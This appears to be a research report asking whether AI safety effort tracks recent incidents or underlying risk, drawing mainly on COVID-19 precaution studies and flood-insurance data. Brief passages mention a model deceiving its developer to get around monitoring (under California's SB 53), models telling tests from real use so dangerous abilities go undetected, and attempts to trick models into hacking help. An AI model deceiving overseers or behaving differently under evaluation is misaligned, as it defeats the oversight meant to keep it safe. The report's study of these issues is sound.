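# Does AI safety effort follow recent incidents or underlying risk? A comparison with precautions during COVID-19

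## What it means for safety effort to follow incidents or risk

AI safety effort is the work people do to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Companies test their models and train them to refuse dangerous requests, governments pass laws and fund research institutes, and foundations pay for studies. Some of this work is done after something goes wrong, and some before. It matters how much of it follows recent incidents and how much follows the danger itself, because danger can grow for a long time without causing an incident that anyone notices.

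In 2020, participants in an online forum debate first compared AI safety effort with precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many people took more care when cases rose and less when they fell, which in turn affected the number of cases. The biologist Joshua Weitz described this loop in McMaster University's *Tension between awareness and fatigue shapes COVID-19 spread*. People who know how severe an epidemic is may change their behaviour, which leads to fewer severe outcomes. If their awareness is short-lived, they tire of the rules and the virus comes back.

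Recent case numbers can also mislead people about present danger. Suppose every infection in a town lasts three weeks. New infections run at 300, 450 and then 600 a week, then fall over the next four weeks to 570, 540, 510 and 480. The number of people infected at any one time is the sum of the latest three weeks. It is 1,350 in the week when new infections peak, rises to 1,710 two weeks later, and is still 1,530 at the end of the four weeks. A resident who stops wearing a mask at that point, because new infections have fallen four weeks in a row, is more likely to meet an infected person than in the week when new infections peaked.

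Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting time-series COVID data*, tested whether people make this mistake. They showed 551 students in Louisiana and Calgary a graph of simulated cases, adding one week of data at a time. After each week, the students rated how concerned they would be about catching the virus and how likely they were to take five precautions, such as wearing a mask. New cases peaked in week three, and active cases (people still infected) peaked in week four. Among students who saw only new and resolved cases, average concern on a five-point scale fell from 3.88 to 3.14 between those two weeks. Printing the number of active cases above the graph did not prevent the drop. Concern held steady, at 4.03 and then 4.00, only among students whose graph showed both active and new cases, with a table of the numbers.

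The experiment is modest evidence about how people behave in a real epidemic, because the gap was a single week, the data were invented, and the students reported only what they intended to do. The students also had some reason to relax, since a fall in new cases suggests less danger in the weeks ahead, even when the present week is the most dangerous so far.

Ducharme (2021), in *Why COVID-19 Case Counts Have Started Falling in the U.S*, reported that daily diagnoses in the country had dropped below 100,000 in early 2021 after record highs. KFF Health News carried a warning at the time that new cases in Los Angeles were falling but still needed to go further down "because it is really high". Part of the fall may have come from reduced testing, after Dodger Stadium switched from testing people to vaccinating them. California officials acknowledged that testing had dropped but said the share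 of positive tests was falling too. Case counts depend on how much testing is done as well as on how much disease there is, and counts of AI incidents similarly depend on how hard people look for them.

### Risk, incidents and effort

The pandemic example depends on the difference between level and growth. The level is the current number of cases or incidents, and growth is how fast that number is changing. Ten AI incidents a month for a year is a steady level with no growth. Two incidents in a month after a year of none is a low level with a sudden rise, and it may well attract more notice.

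Underlying risk is how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be, whether or not anything has gone wrong recently. A chemical plant with a corroded valve is dangerous even before the valve fails.

In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Official definitions differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts "near harm" events. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm and classifies events that could plausibly have led to it as "AI hazards". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act bases its definition of a "serious incident" mainly on realised harm. California's SB 53 also covers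 some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The same event could therefore be a reportable incident under California law but not under EU law. The broader definition suits a study of reactions because a near miss that becomes public can alarm people as much as an injury.

Protective effort is anything people do to lower a risk. It includes attention (news coverage, public worry, hearings), spending, and the safeguards that directly protect people from a system. Researchers need to measure these separately because they don't always change together. Even in the student experiment, concern fell by 0.74 points between the two critical weeks, while willingness to take precautions fell by 0.35.

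With AI, the gap between effort and protection can be wider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers, warns that developing better tools for managing risk does little by itself to get them adopted, and that some kinds of incident may persist even though established practice could prevent them. Governments show a similar pattern. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

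The best measure of a safeguard is what it stops. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates measure protection directly, which a research budget or a count of newspaper articles cannot do. Such numbers are scarce in public policy. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness, and that some measure only inputs.

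The three kinds of effort also change at different speeds: headlines within a day, budgets usually once a year, and laws even more slowly. A researcher who counts only headlines will probably conclude that all safety effort follows incidents, and one who counts only laws could miss a reaction that took two years to become law.

### Three hypotheses

If safety effort follows incidents, it rises sharply after a salient event and fades when no new ones occur. The size of the rise depends on how vivid and well publicised the event was. Effort does not change when risk increases without producing an event.

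If safety effort follows risk, it changes with capability tests, wider deployment and forecasts, even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. No such attack had prompted the safeguards. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after an AI model beat a government hacking test, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If effort follows risk, it should also fall when risk falls, even soon after a disaster.

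Safety effort can also follow incidents because they are evidence about underlying risk, which nobody observes directly. If a breach occurs that engineers believed impossible, they should revise their beliefs, and some increase in effort is then reasonable. Unlike a mere reaction, this increase should be large when the incident was surprising and small when people already expected events of that kind at about that rate. It should also last until new evidence or a repair gives a reason to relax. A quiet period is evidence too, but it is weak evidence if few people were using the systems or looking for trouble.

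| Situation | Effort follows incidents | Effort follows risk | Effort treats incidents as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous incident of a kind that experts expected | Jumps, then fades | Stays the same | Changes little |
| An obscure near miss that exposes an unknown weakness | Stays the same | Rises only if tests or forecasts change too | Rises and stays up |
| A year without incidents while models gain dangerous abilities | Fades | Rises | Rises, with some allowance for the quiet year |

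The first two rows are the most useful for research because they cover incidents that are famous or informative but not both, while most incidents are both or neither.

Policymakers may also follow incidents without intending to. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A government that waits for proof of harm will act after incidents, even if its officials care only about risk. Its record would look the same as a panicking government's, at least until the quiet period after an incident. A government that had learned something would then keep its new safeguards.

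### Telling the three apart

To choose between these explanations, a researcher first needs to know when a company or legislature began the work, since a law that passes a month after an incident may have been in committee for a year. Two possible causes, such as a test result and an incident, can also arrive close together. OpenAI announced that early evaluations of Astra could not rule out its "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", a platform where developers share AI models. So OpenAI was responding to a test result when a real breach had also occurred, and an outsider who saw only that its security work increased could not tell which had caused the increase.

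Measuring safety effort before an incident helps show whether the incident changed it. If effort was already climbing at the same rate, the incident probably explains little. Comparing places also helps. *The impact of government actions and risk perception* examined self-protective behaviour before and after changes in the strictness of government rules. People in Cyprus, Greece and the United Kingdom relaxed at about the time their governments did. People in Germany, Ireland and the United States kept up their precautions, and those in Spain, Latvia and Switzerland increased them. A study of Greece alone would have wrongly suggested that people generally relax when their governments do.

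*Pandemic risk-related behaviour change in England from June 2020 to March 2022* drew on surveys of over two million people and found that protective behaviour peaked in January 2021, when 20.8% reported shielding or taking specific precautions. England was then in its third national lockdown, so even with a sample this large, we can't tell from the date of the peak how much of the caution came from fear of the virus and how much from the law.

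The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of risk that does not depend on incidents. Without one, a researcher cannot tell a justified reaction from an exaggerated one, or notice that risk rose while effort did not. The World Internet Conference bases its risk analysis on a combination of safety evaluations, incident statistics and expert judgement. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it would be circular here, because a series of incidents would raise the measured risk and make any reaction to them look like a response to risk.

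### Stand-ins for underlying risk

There is no agreed measure of overall AI risk. A single number would have to weigh fraud and deepfakes, which are common, against catastrophes that have never happened, and there is no accepted way to do that. Basic facts are also missing for some of the gravest dangers. The United Nations panel considers the extent of the risk that AI will help people create pandemics "poorly understood". Researchers therefore rely on partial proxies, mainly capability evaluations, the scale of use and expert forecasts.

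Capability evaluations measure what a model can do in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for models to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on December 1, 2026, reports results from the hardest of these networks. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

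This is strong evidence that the models' abilities rose, but weaker evidence about risk, because AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that 41% of forbidden requests got past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals, compared with 8.5% for Astra, the newer model. Astra can do more damage but is harder to misuse, so these results don't settle whether the public is in more danger. Evaluations can also understate risk. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

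The scale of use indicates exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. In July 2026, the United Nations panel estimated that over a billion people used conversational AI every week. If incidents and use both double, the rate per user stays the same, but the total harm increases. The number of users is a crude measure of exposure, because a person asking for a recipe counts the same as a company that lets an AI agent run its servers.

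Forecasts are the only one of the three that concern the future, and the nearest current example covers ability rather than harm. AISI estimates how long a hacking task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can complete on its own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to nearly six times. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the projections. Forecasting harm would also require estimating how many attackers will gain access to such models and how quickly defenders will use them to repair their systems.

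## How precautions followed recent cases during COVID-19

Precautions are easier to study for COVID-19 than for AI because researchers could measure the danger separately from people's response to it. Health agencies reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and Google published daily figures on how much people moved around. Epidemiologists could therefore use equations to model awareness feedback, in which visible harm makes people more cautious and their caution then reduces the harm, and compare the results with what people did.

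### A model in which people respond to deaths

*Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) starts with a standard epidemic model, which divides a population into people who can still catch the virus, people who have caught it but can't yet pass it on, infectious people, and people who have recovered or died. In this model, people keep meeting at the same rate no matter how many are dying. Infections grow until too few people are left to infect, and the epidemic fades after one large peak.

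How fast an epidemic grows depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. R0 is its value at the start, before anyone is immune or takes precautions. In most of their simulations, Weitz and colleagues set R0 at 3 by assuming that an infectious person infects someone every two days on average and stays infectious for six days. Once two-thirds of the population is immune, each infected person infects an average of one person instead of three, so the epidemic stops growing.

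To this they added caution, by dividing transmission by

1 + (δ/δc)^k

Here δ is the current number of deaths per day, and δc is the number at which caution cuts transmission in half, because the fraction is then 1 and the divisor is 2. The exponent k sets how sharply people respond. With k = 1, they become gradually more careful as deaths rise. With a larger k, they mostly ignore death rates well below δc and react strongly to rates above it.

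For a population of 10 million with R0 = 3 and δc = 50 deaths a day, the formula gives these reproduction numbers while almost everyone is still susceptible:

| Deaths per day | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 71 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Infections hold steady when each infected person infects exactly one other, which early in an epidemic means

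R0 / (1 + (δ/δc)^k) = 1

It follows that (δ/δc)^k = R0 − 1. Taking the k-th root and multiplying by δc gives the death rate at which the epidemic levels off:

δ ≈ δc(R0 − 1)^(1/k)

In the example, R0 − 1 is 2. With k = 1 the plateau is 50 × 2, or 100 deaths a day. With k = 2 it is 50 × √2, or about 71, and with k = 4 it is about 59. Deaths tend back toward the plateau without anyone in the model aiming for it, because people relax when deaths fall below it, which raises infections, and take more care when deaths go above it, which lowers infections.

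The plateau can last a long time. Weitz and colleagues assume that 1% of infected people die, so 71 deaths a day correspond to about 7,100 new infections a day. After 100 days at that rate, about 7% of the population has caught the virus. If everyone then dropped their precautions, the reproduction number would jump back to about 2.8, nearly as high as at the start. Even after months of flat deaths, the danger of a large epidemic has hardly changed.

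The plateau formula does not include the share of infected people who die. If a new treatment halved that share, deaths would drop at first, but people would then relax, and infections would climb until they had doubled and deaths were back at 71 a day. While the plateau lasted, the treatment would allow more social contact but save no lives. People would probably not offset the treatment completely, since they also care about becoming ill, but the example shows how a response to visible harm can undo an improvement in safety.

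### Delays, waves and memory

Deaths are a late signal of infections. In a fuller version of the model, people who die spend an average of two days infected but not yet infectious, six days infectious, and then 7 to 28 days in hospital. They therefore die an average of 15 to 36 days after infection.

Suppose the gap is three weeks and infections are doubling every week. When deaths reach 71 a day, they reflect the 7,100 daily infections of three weeks earlier. Infections have doubled three times since then, to nearly 57,000 a day. The overshoot in the model is smaller, because people become more careful as soon as deaths start to rise, but infections still go past the plateau. Deaths then keep climbing for weeks after people have changed their behaviour. At 100 deaths a day, with k = 2, the reproduction number is 0.6 and infections fall quickly. People stay careful while deaths remain high,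 even after infections have dropped below the plateau. When deaths come down, people relax. Most of them are still susceptible, so the next wave begins. Longer hospital stays produce larger waves in the simulations.

Waves of infection can occur even without reporting delays. In *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, Manrubia and Zanette (2021) simulated 10 million people who cut their exposure in proportion to the share of the population currently infected and regained some confidence each time they took a risk without catching the virus. The simulations included no lockdowns or reporting delays. One produced three waves, and another, in which confidence returned four times as fast, produced nine. As the number of waves increased, the average reproduction number approached 1.

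Weitz and colleagues also modelled people with longer memories, who respond to total deaths so far as well as to the current day's deaths. They added a term to the divisor, (D/Dc)^k, in which D is total deaths and Dc is the total at which the term equals 1. Total deaths can't fall, so the caution they prompt never relaxes. With R0 = 3 and k = 2, once total deaths reach twice Dc, the added term is at least 4 and the divisor is at least 5. The reproduction number then stays at 0.6 or less even on days when nobody dies, so in this model the epidemic declines, whereas it levels off if people respond only to current deaths.

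### The test in 17 states

Weitz and colleagues compared the model with data on deaths and mobility from the 17 US states where smoothed daily deaths had peaked above ten by June 7, 2020. They combined five of Google's measures, such as visits to shops and time spent at home, into a single mobility index. If people respond to deaths, mobility should fall until deaths peak, then recover as deaths decline, or stay low for longer if people have long memories.

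In most of the states, mobility began to rise before daily deaths peaked. Only Washington matched the model's prediction, though New York came close, with mobility rising almost in step with the fall in deaths.

Weitz and colleagues attribute the early rebound in mobility to fatigue. They built another version of the model in which mobility gradually returns to normal as total deaths rise. With fatigue alone, the modeled epidemic was far larger and ended only when enough people were immune. To reproduce the pattern in the states, they also had to assume that each contact became permanently less risky, for example because people wore masks. With both assumptions, modeled deaths peaked once, shortly after mobility reached its lowest point. They designed this version after seeing the data and call it a proof of concept, so it shows only that fatigue could explain the early rebound.

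Falling case counts, rather than fatigue, could also explain why people went out more while deaths were still rising. Infections peak weeks before deaths, so people who followed daily case reports could have seen improvement before deaths peaked. Mobility data alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Growth that hovered around zero

Data on the epidemic's path fit the feedback idea better than the mobility data do. *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19* (Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha, 2024) estimated how fast daily deaths were growing in places around the world. Growth rates fell rapidly from high levels during the first 30 days of the epidemic, then fluctuated substantially around 0%. Zero growth corresponds to a reproduction number of about 1, the level towards which the awareness feedback pushes it. A standard model in which people don't change their behaviour predicts a single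 rise and fall.

The fluctuations were large, however, and large differences between places remained, so few places can have settled on a smooth plateau. Governments could also have produced the same pattern. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* points out that officials imposed lockdowns and mask mandates when cases surged. A government that tightens its rules in a surge and loosens them afterwards will hold growth near zero even if citizens ignore case counts.

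*Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (Omori, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effects of government rules from those of voluntary caution in seven regions, including England, Florida, Tokyo and Qatar. It uses case data from 2020, before new variants complicated the analysis. One model explains transmission by weather and government rules, and another by weather and Google's mobility data. The paper's preferred model combines weather and rules with a voluntary response to the number of newly reported cases. This model fits best in all seven regions, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

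The voluntary response in this model has nearly the same form as the one Weitz and colleagues used. Omori and colleagues multiply transmission by

1 − p × J^n / (K^n + J^n)

where J is the number of cases reported per day, K is the number that produces half of the maximum response, n is the sharpness and p is the largest reduction that caution can achieve. If p is 1, the expression simplifies to 1/(1 + (J/K)^n), which is the earlier formula with cases in place of deaths. The difference is that K rises with the total number of cases so far, so people need ever larger numbers to react as strongly as before.

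Omori and colleagues estimate that government rules accounted for most of the first fall in transmission in New York and England. In later phases, they attribute most of the reduction in Tokyo, Florida, Victoria and Hong Kong to voluntary caution. But they infer caution from the same case counts that they use it to explain, so their measure can include the effects of other things that reduced transmission. They acknowledge that people in places such as Hong Kong may have been responding to government warnings as much as to case numbers. Their model also predicted winter surges in Hong Kong and Qatar that did not happen, and they credit contact tracing and quarantine for preventing them.

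New York City provides further evidence that behaviour matters. *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025) found that a model without any behavioural response fitted hospital admissions in the first wave reasonably well but missed the second wave. Some researchers now include behavioural responses in their forecasts. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital admissions to estimate how strongly people weigh the risk of infection against the burden of precautions, and then predicts infections month by month.

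### Getting used to bad news

Habituation means that people respond less and less to the same amount of bad news. Heinlein and De Domenico (2023) looked for it in nine European countries between March and December 2020, in *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In the spring, a few dozen cases were enough to empty shops and restaurants, but by the end of the year it took far more cases to produce a similar response.

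In the model, people start taking precautions at a rate that depends on reported cases, and give them up at a constant rate because precautions are burdensome. The model multiplies each day's case count by (t + 1)^a, where t is the number of days since the start and a is zero or negative. If a were −0.5, a case reported on day 99 would have a tenth of the weight of a case on day 0, so it would take ten times as many cases to prompt the same reaction. With this one adjustment, the model reproduced the first drop in visits to shops and leisure venues almost exactly in all nine countries, and the general course of the second drop.

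Studies of single cities found similar changes. In Seoul, according to *Running the COVID-19 marathon* (2020), subway ridership fell as cases rose in the first wave but recovered slightly as they rose in the second. Ridership was 40.8% below normal at the first peak and 20.9% below normal at the second. *Influence of trip distance and population density on intra-city mobility patterns* (2022) reports that people in Tokyo reacted less to case numbers between September 2020 and March 2021 than in the early months, and that the second non-compulsory lockdown had less effect than the first.

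Much of the weaker response to reported cases later in 2020 may have had causes other than habituation. Countries tested few people early in the year, so each reported case then indicated more undetected infections than one in the autumn. People who gave each case less weight later in the year may have been judging the danger correctly. They had also learned about masks. A commuter who returned to the subway in a mask had replaced one precaution with another, but in mobility data this looks like giving up precautions. Omori and colleagues found that mobility gradually returned towards normal in all seven regions they studied, while the estimated effect of caution on transmission stayed high.

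Heinlein and De Domenico did not model government rules separately, and their model missed a second drop in German mobility in December 2020 that followed new restrictions. *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zozmann, Schüler and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both voluntary caution and rules had reduced mobility in Germany in autumn 2020, and that both effects may have weakened over time. It points to falling perceptions of risk and declining trust in the government as possible reasons. Most earlier attempts to separate the two effects covered only the first weeks of the pandemic, when fear was at its highest.

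A survey can record mask-wearing and social contacts directly, which avoids some of the problems with mobility data. *Pandemic risk-related behaviour change in England from June 2020 to March 2022* (2025) reports a large survey in which caution fell while infections rose in early 2022. In March, 6.37% of people tested positive, the highest share in the study. Between January and March, the proportion who wore face coverings outside the home fell from 91.6% to 63.2%, the lowest the study recorded, and the proportion reporting no contacts outside the home fell from 51.3% to 41.2%. Because both precautions declined, people can't have been replacing one with the other.

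The survey paper treats this as evidence of pandemic fatigue, but by 2022 most people had been vaccinated, and the Omicron variant tended to cause milder illness. Infection was more likely than ever before but less dangerous to the average person. Behaviour also closely followed official rules. Answers to four survey questions accounted for about 98% of the variation in an index of how strict the rules were. The paper states that it cannot establish whether people changed their behaviour before or after the rules changed.

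### New cases and active cases

The experiment with simulated case graphs by Harman and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties. The students who took part faced no changing laws or vaccines and did not have months to grow tired of precautions. Harman and colleagues knew exactly how many people in the simulated city were infected, and they randomly assigned the students to different versions of the graph. These features make the experiment the closest test of the claim that people relax before the danger has fallen.

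The researchers expected students to confuse a flow, such as new cases, with the stock it feeds, such as active cases. This is like assuming a bath starts to empty as soon as someone turns the tap down a little. Earlier experiments had found that even people trained in mathematics often assume a stock must fall when its inflow falls, for example when they judge how cutting carbon emissions affects the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

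The students made the same kind of error. More than 60% of those who saw only new and resolved cases became less concerned in the week when active cases peaked. Across all the weeks, this group's concern had a correlation of 0.49 with new cases and only 0.27 with active cases (1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect proportion).

Concern also fell, from 4.07 to 3.63, among students who saw a separate graph of active cases beside the first graph, even though they had no need to calculate anything. Concern held steady in the group whose graph showed active cases on the same axes as new cases, where active cases formed by far the tallest line. In that group, concern had a correlation of 0.46 with new cases and 0.41 with active cases. Harman and colleagues designed this graph on the assumption that people follow whatever is most prominent, so the students may have followed the tallest line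 without learning how infections accumulate.

The experiment doesn't show whether people respond to the number of new cases or to the direction of the trend. Between weeks three and four, the number fell and the trend turned from rising to falling, so students responding to either one would have relaxed their precautions.

### Current infections are part of the risk

Following recent cases can be a way of following risk, because the chance of catching a virus depends on how many people have it. Suppose someone has dinner with ten randomly chosen people. If 0.1% of the population is infected, the chance that at least one guest has the virus is about 1%. At 2% it is 18%, and at the 6.37% measured in England in March 2022 it is 48%. Someone who goes to the dinner when infections are low and stays at home when they are high is responding to real danger. *Pandemic responsiveness*, a study of distancing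 in US counties, assumes this and predicts that people will keep more distance where the local outbreak is worse.

There is good evidence that many people took more precautions when recent local cases were high. Shoemaker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of local COVID-19 incidence on health care personnel risk perception*, sent monthly surveys to 1,590 health workers in Utah from December 2021 to May 2022. When there were at least 100 new cases per 100,000 people, workers rated their risk of infection in the coming month 0.60 points higher on a four-point scale than when there were fewer than ten. They also took part in an average of 0.68 fewer social activities, out of nine that included eating in a restaurant and going to a gym. At 50 to 100 cases the reduction was 0.32, so the response grew with the number of cases.

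The response was also small. Incidence was at least ten times as high in the high periods as in the low ones, but the average worker gave up less than one activity. Unless they became much more careful in other ways, these workers accepted far more risk in the high periods. Only 15% of the workers invited volunteered, and health workers presumably follow case numbers more closely than most people do.

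Even a sensible response to current infections overlooks the risk of another large wave. Current prevalence determines how risky it is to go out to dinner tonight, but the risk of another wave depends mainly on how many people are still susceptible and how easily the virus spreads among them. In the worked example, 93% of the population remained susceptible after 100 days on the plateau. Each person who relaxes because infections are low may be right about their own risk that week, but when millions of people relax together, the next wave begins. People who go out also put others at risk, which someone thinking only of their own health has no reason to consider.

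The COVID-19 comparison has to distinguish two kinds of risk. The immediate danger to one person rises and falls with cases, so that person's caution should too. The danger to a population over the coming year can stay high even while cases are low, and only this longer-term danger resembles the underlying risk that AI safety effort is supposed to reduce. Models strongly support the claim that people neglect it, but the evidence in the data is mostly indirect.

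People do not always take more precautions as cases rise. *The dynamics of risk perceptions and precautionary behavior* (Ibuka, Chapman and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 1,290 American adults during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, conducted over the month from April 28. Confirmed cases rose throughout, and respondents became slightly more likely to expect infection. But they became less interested in vaccines and preventive drugs, and a smaller share looked for information about the disease. Newspaper coverage fell over the same weeks, from 408 articles on April 30 to 22 on May 25. In states with more cases per person, people thought infection more likely but took no more precautions.

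These results suggest that news coverage can affect precautions more than the number of cases does, although the correlations between coverage and precautions were weak, at 0.10 or less. Respondents also came to expect fewer deaths worldwide over the weeks. They may have lost interest in vaccines because the disease was proving milder than they had feared, which would again be reasonable.

### Level and growth

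Almost all of this evidence concerns the number of cases or deaths, not whether that number was rising or falling. Weitz and colleagues made caution depend on deaths per day, Omori and colleagues made it depend on reported cases, and Shoemaker and colleagues compared periods with more and fewer cases. To test whether people take more care when cases are rising than when they are falling, a researcher would compare two weeks with the same number of cases, one during a rise and one during a fall. If people respond only to the number of cases, they should be equally careful in both weeks.

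Responding to growth in infections can also be sensible. If infections double each week for four weeks, total infections over the month are 15 times those of the first week. If they halve each week, the total is less than twice the first week's. The trend therefore matters much more for deciding whether to book a trip for next month than for deciding whether to wear a mask this afternoon.

Direct evidence on whether people responded to how fast cases were growing comes mainly from the United States in the spring of 2020. *Mobile phone location data reveal the effect and geographic variation* (2020) found a correlation of 0.53 between how fast total infections grew in a state and how fast the time people spent at home increased. But states with fast growth also reached high case numbers, so people could have been responding to the number of cases rather than its growth.

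*Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic* (Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf, 2020) uses data from March 7 to June 3 to model visits to workplaces, shops, grocery stores and transit stations. The model includes state policies and both the number of new cases and their weekly growth, in the state and in the country. Faster growth in national cases was associated with fewer visits to all four kinds of place, even after accounting for the number of national cases. The estimates imply that if national cases doubled in a week, visits to shops and leisure venues would be about 13 percentage points lower than if cases had stayed flat. About 7 of those points come from the higher number of cases and 6 from the growth itself. The 6 points would disappear as soon as cases stopped rising, even if cases stayed at their new level.

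This is the best evidence that people responded to growth, but it is weak. Every state shared the same national figures, so the result depends on about 13 weeks in one country, when much else was changing. For example, about 80% of states closed their schools within a day or two of March 15. When Chernozhukov and colleagues added the national figures, the estimated effect of school closures on visits to shops and leisure venues shrank from 25 percentage points to less than 3. The data could not show whether people had reacted to the closures or to the national news.

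Faster growth in a state's own cases, by contrast, was associated with slightly more movement when national figures were included. This may be because movement spreads the virus, so cases grow faster where people go out more. When Chernozhukov and colleagues used deaths instead of cases and left out the national figures, faster growth was associated with fewer visits to workplaces, shops and transit stations. For workplaces, this association almost disappeared when they added national deaths.

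Governments may have responded to growth in cases more clearly than individuals did. Federal guidelines advised states to reopen after a "downward trajectory of documented cases within a 14-day period". Under that rule, a state could qualify with many cases if they had fallen for two weeks, but not with a few cases that were rising slightly. Some of the apparent public response to growth could therefore be people returning to shops and workplaces because their state had allowed those places to reopen.

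## How precautions rise and fade after rare disasters

Taking more care when COVID-19 cases were high made some sense, because infected people spread the virus. But a flood this year does not make one next year more likely, so a homeowner who buys insurance after a flood is not responding to a higher risk. Major floods in any one town, like serious AI failures, are also rare, and most people have little experience to judge them by.

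### Flood insurance

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured how floods affected purchases of flood insurance in the United States. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners choose each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. Gallagher matched records of these policies with 643 major floods between 1990 and 2007, then compared policies per person in each flooded community with the year before the flood. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, such as a recession.

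The number of flood insurance policies in a community was flat before a flood. It rose 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the next year at 9% above its pre-flood level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years the effect was too small to detect. The pattern repeated when another flood hit the same community.

Neither prices nor risk can easily explain why insurance take-up jumped after a flood and then declined. The government set rates nationally and did not raise them for people whose homes had flooded. Gallagher found no evidence that major floods tended to follow one another from year to year. Towns might have needed less insurance because they built defences after a flood, but most large flood-control projects in the country were finished before 1980. It is a strong assumption that each community's flood risk stayed constant for decades, but a gradual change in risk would not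 produce a sudden jump followed by a decline. Most likely, homeowners changed their beliefs about a danger that had stayed much the same.

People also reacted to floods they had only seen on television. American television markets are large (the Minneapolis market stretches more than 400 miles), so a flood can dominate the local news in towns that stayed dry. Flood insurance take-up in dry communities that shared a market with a flooded one rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Homeowners far from the flood reacted as much as those nearby. They also reacted no more strongly to a flood in the county whose flood history was most like their own, although that flood was arguably the most relevant to them. The economist Rickard used data on Facebook friendships and found that people also buy more flood insurance after their friends experience floods.

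A jump after a flood could still be sensible learning. Gallagher tested this with a standard formula for updating a belief about how often something happens:

expected chance of a flood = (S + α) / (t + α + β)

Here t is the number of years on record and S is the number of those years with a flood. The homeowner's initial belief is represented by α and β, as if the homeowner had already seen α years with a flood and β years without one. Suppose α is 1, β is 9, and five of the 50 years on record had a flood. The expected chance of a flood is 6/60, or 10% a year. If there is a flood the next year, the expected chance rises to 7/61, or about 11.5%.

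A homeowner who gives older years less weight reacts more strongly. Suppose each year counts 80% as much as the year after it, so 50 years of records carry the weight of about five. Suppose also that the expected chance again starts at 10%.

| Homeowner | Before the flood | Just after it | After five dry years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the full record | 10% | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| Discounts older years | 10% | 16% | 9.7% |

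When Gallagher simulated beliefs in this way for real communities, the model that used the full flood record generally predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. Models that gave less weight to older floods fit better.

Past floods could lose influence without anyone forgetting them if newcomers replace the residents who lived through them. An average of 5.5% of a county's residents were newcomers each year, and at that rate about 40% of the people who lived through a flood would have been replaced nine years later. A model in which people know only about floods that happened while they lived in the county could also match the data. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because insurance fell faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but Gallagher found no clear difference between counties with high and low migration.

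It is also unclear whether the mistake is buying flood insurance after a flood or dropping it later. If people overestimate the danger just after a flood, letting the policy lapse corrects an error. Most economists who study the subject think too few households have flood insurance, which suggests dropping it does more harm. But the government set premiums 30–40% above expected losses to cover its costs, so some households may have had good reason not to buy.

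More recent figures are harder to interpret because prices have changed. A year after Hurricane Helene struck the American South in September 2024, four of the six affected states had fewer flood policies than before, according to Insurify's *With National Flood Insurance Program Set to Expire, Fewer Are Buying Flood*. MoneyGeek (2026) reports that fewer than one home in 60 has a federal policy in the 23 counties of western North Carolina in Helene's path. But the federal programme had recently changed how it sets prices, and *To Improve Is to Change* (Ortega and Petkov, 2024) found that this led more people to drop their policies and fewer to buy new ones. People may have learned as much from Helene as from earlier floods and still decided that insurance cost too much.

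### How people judge rare dangers

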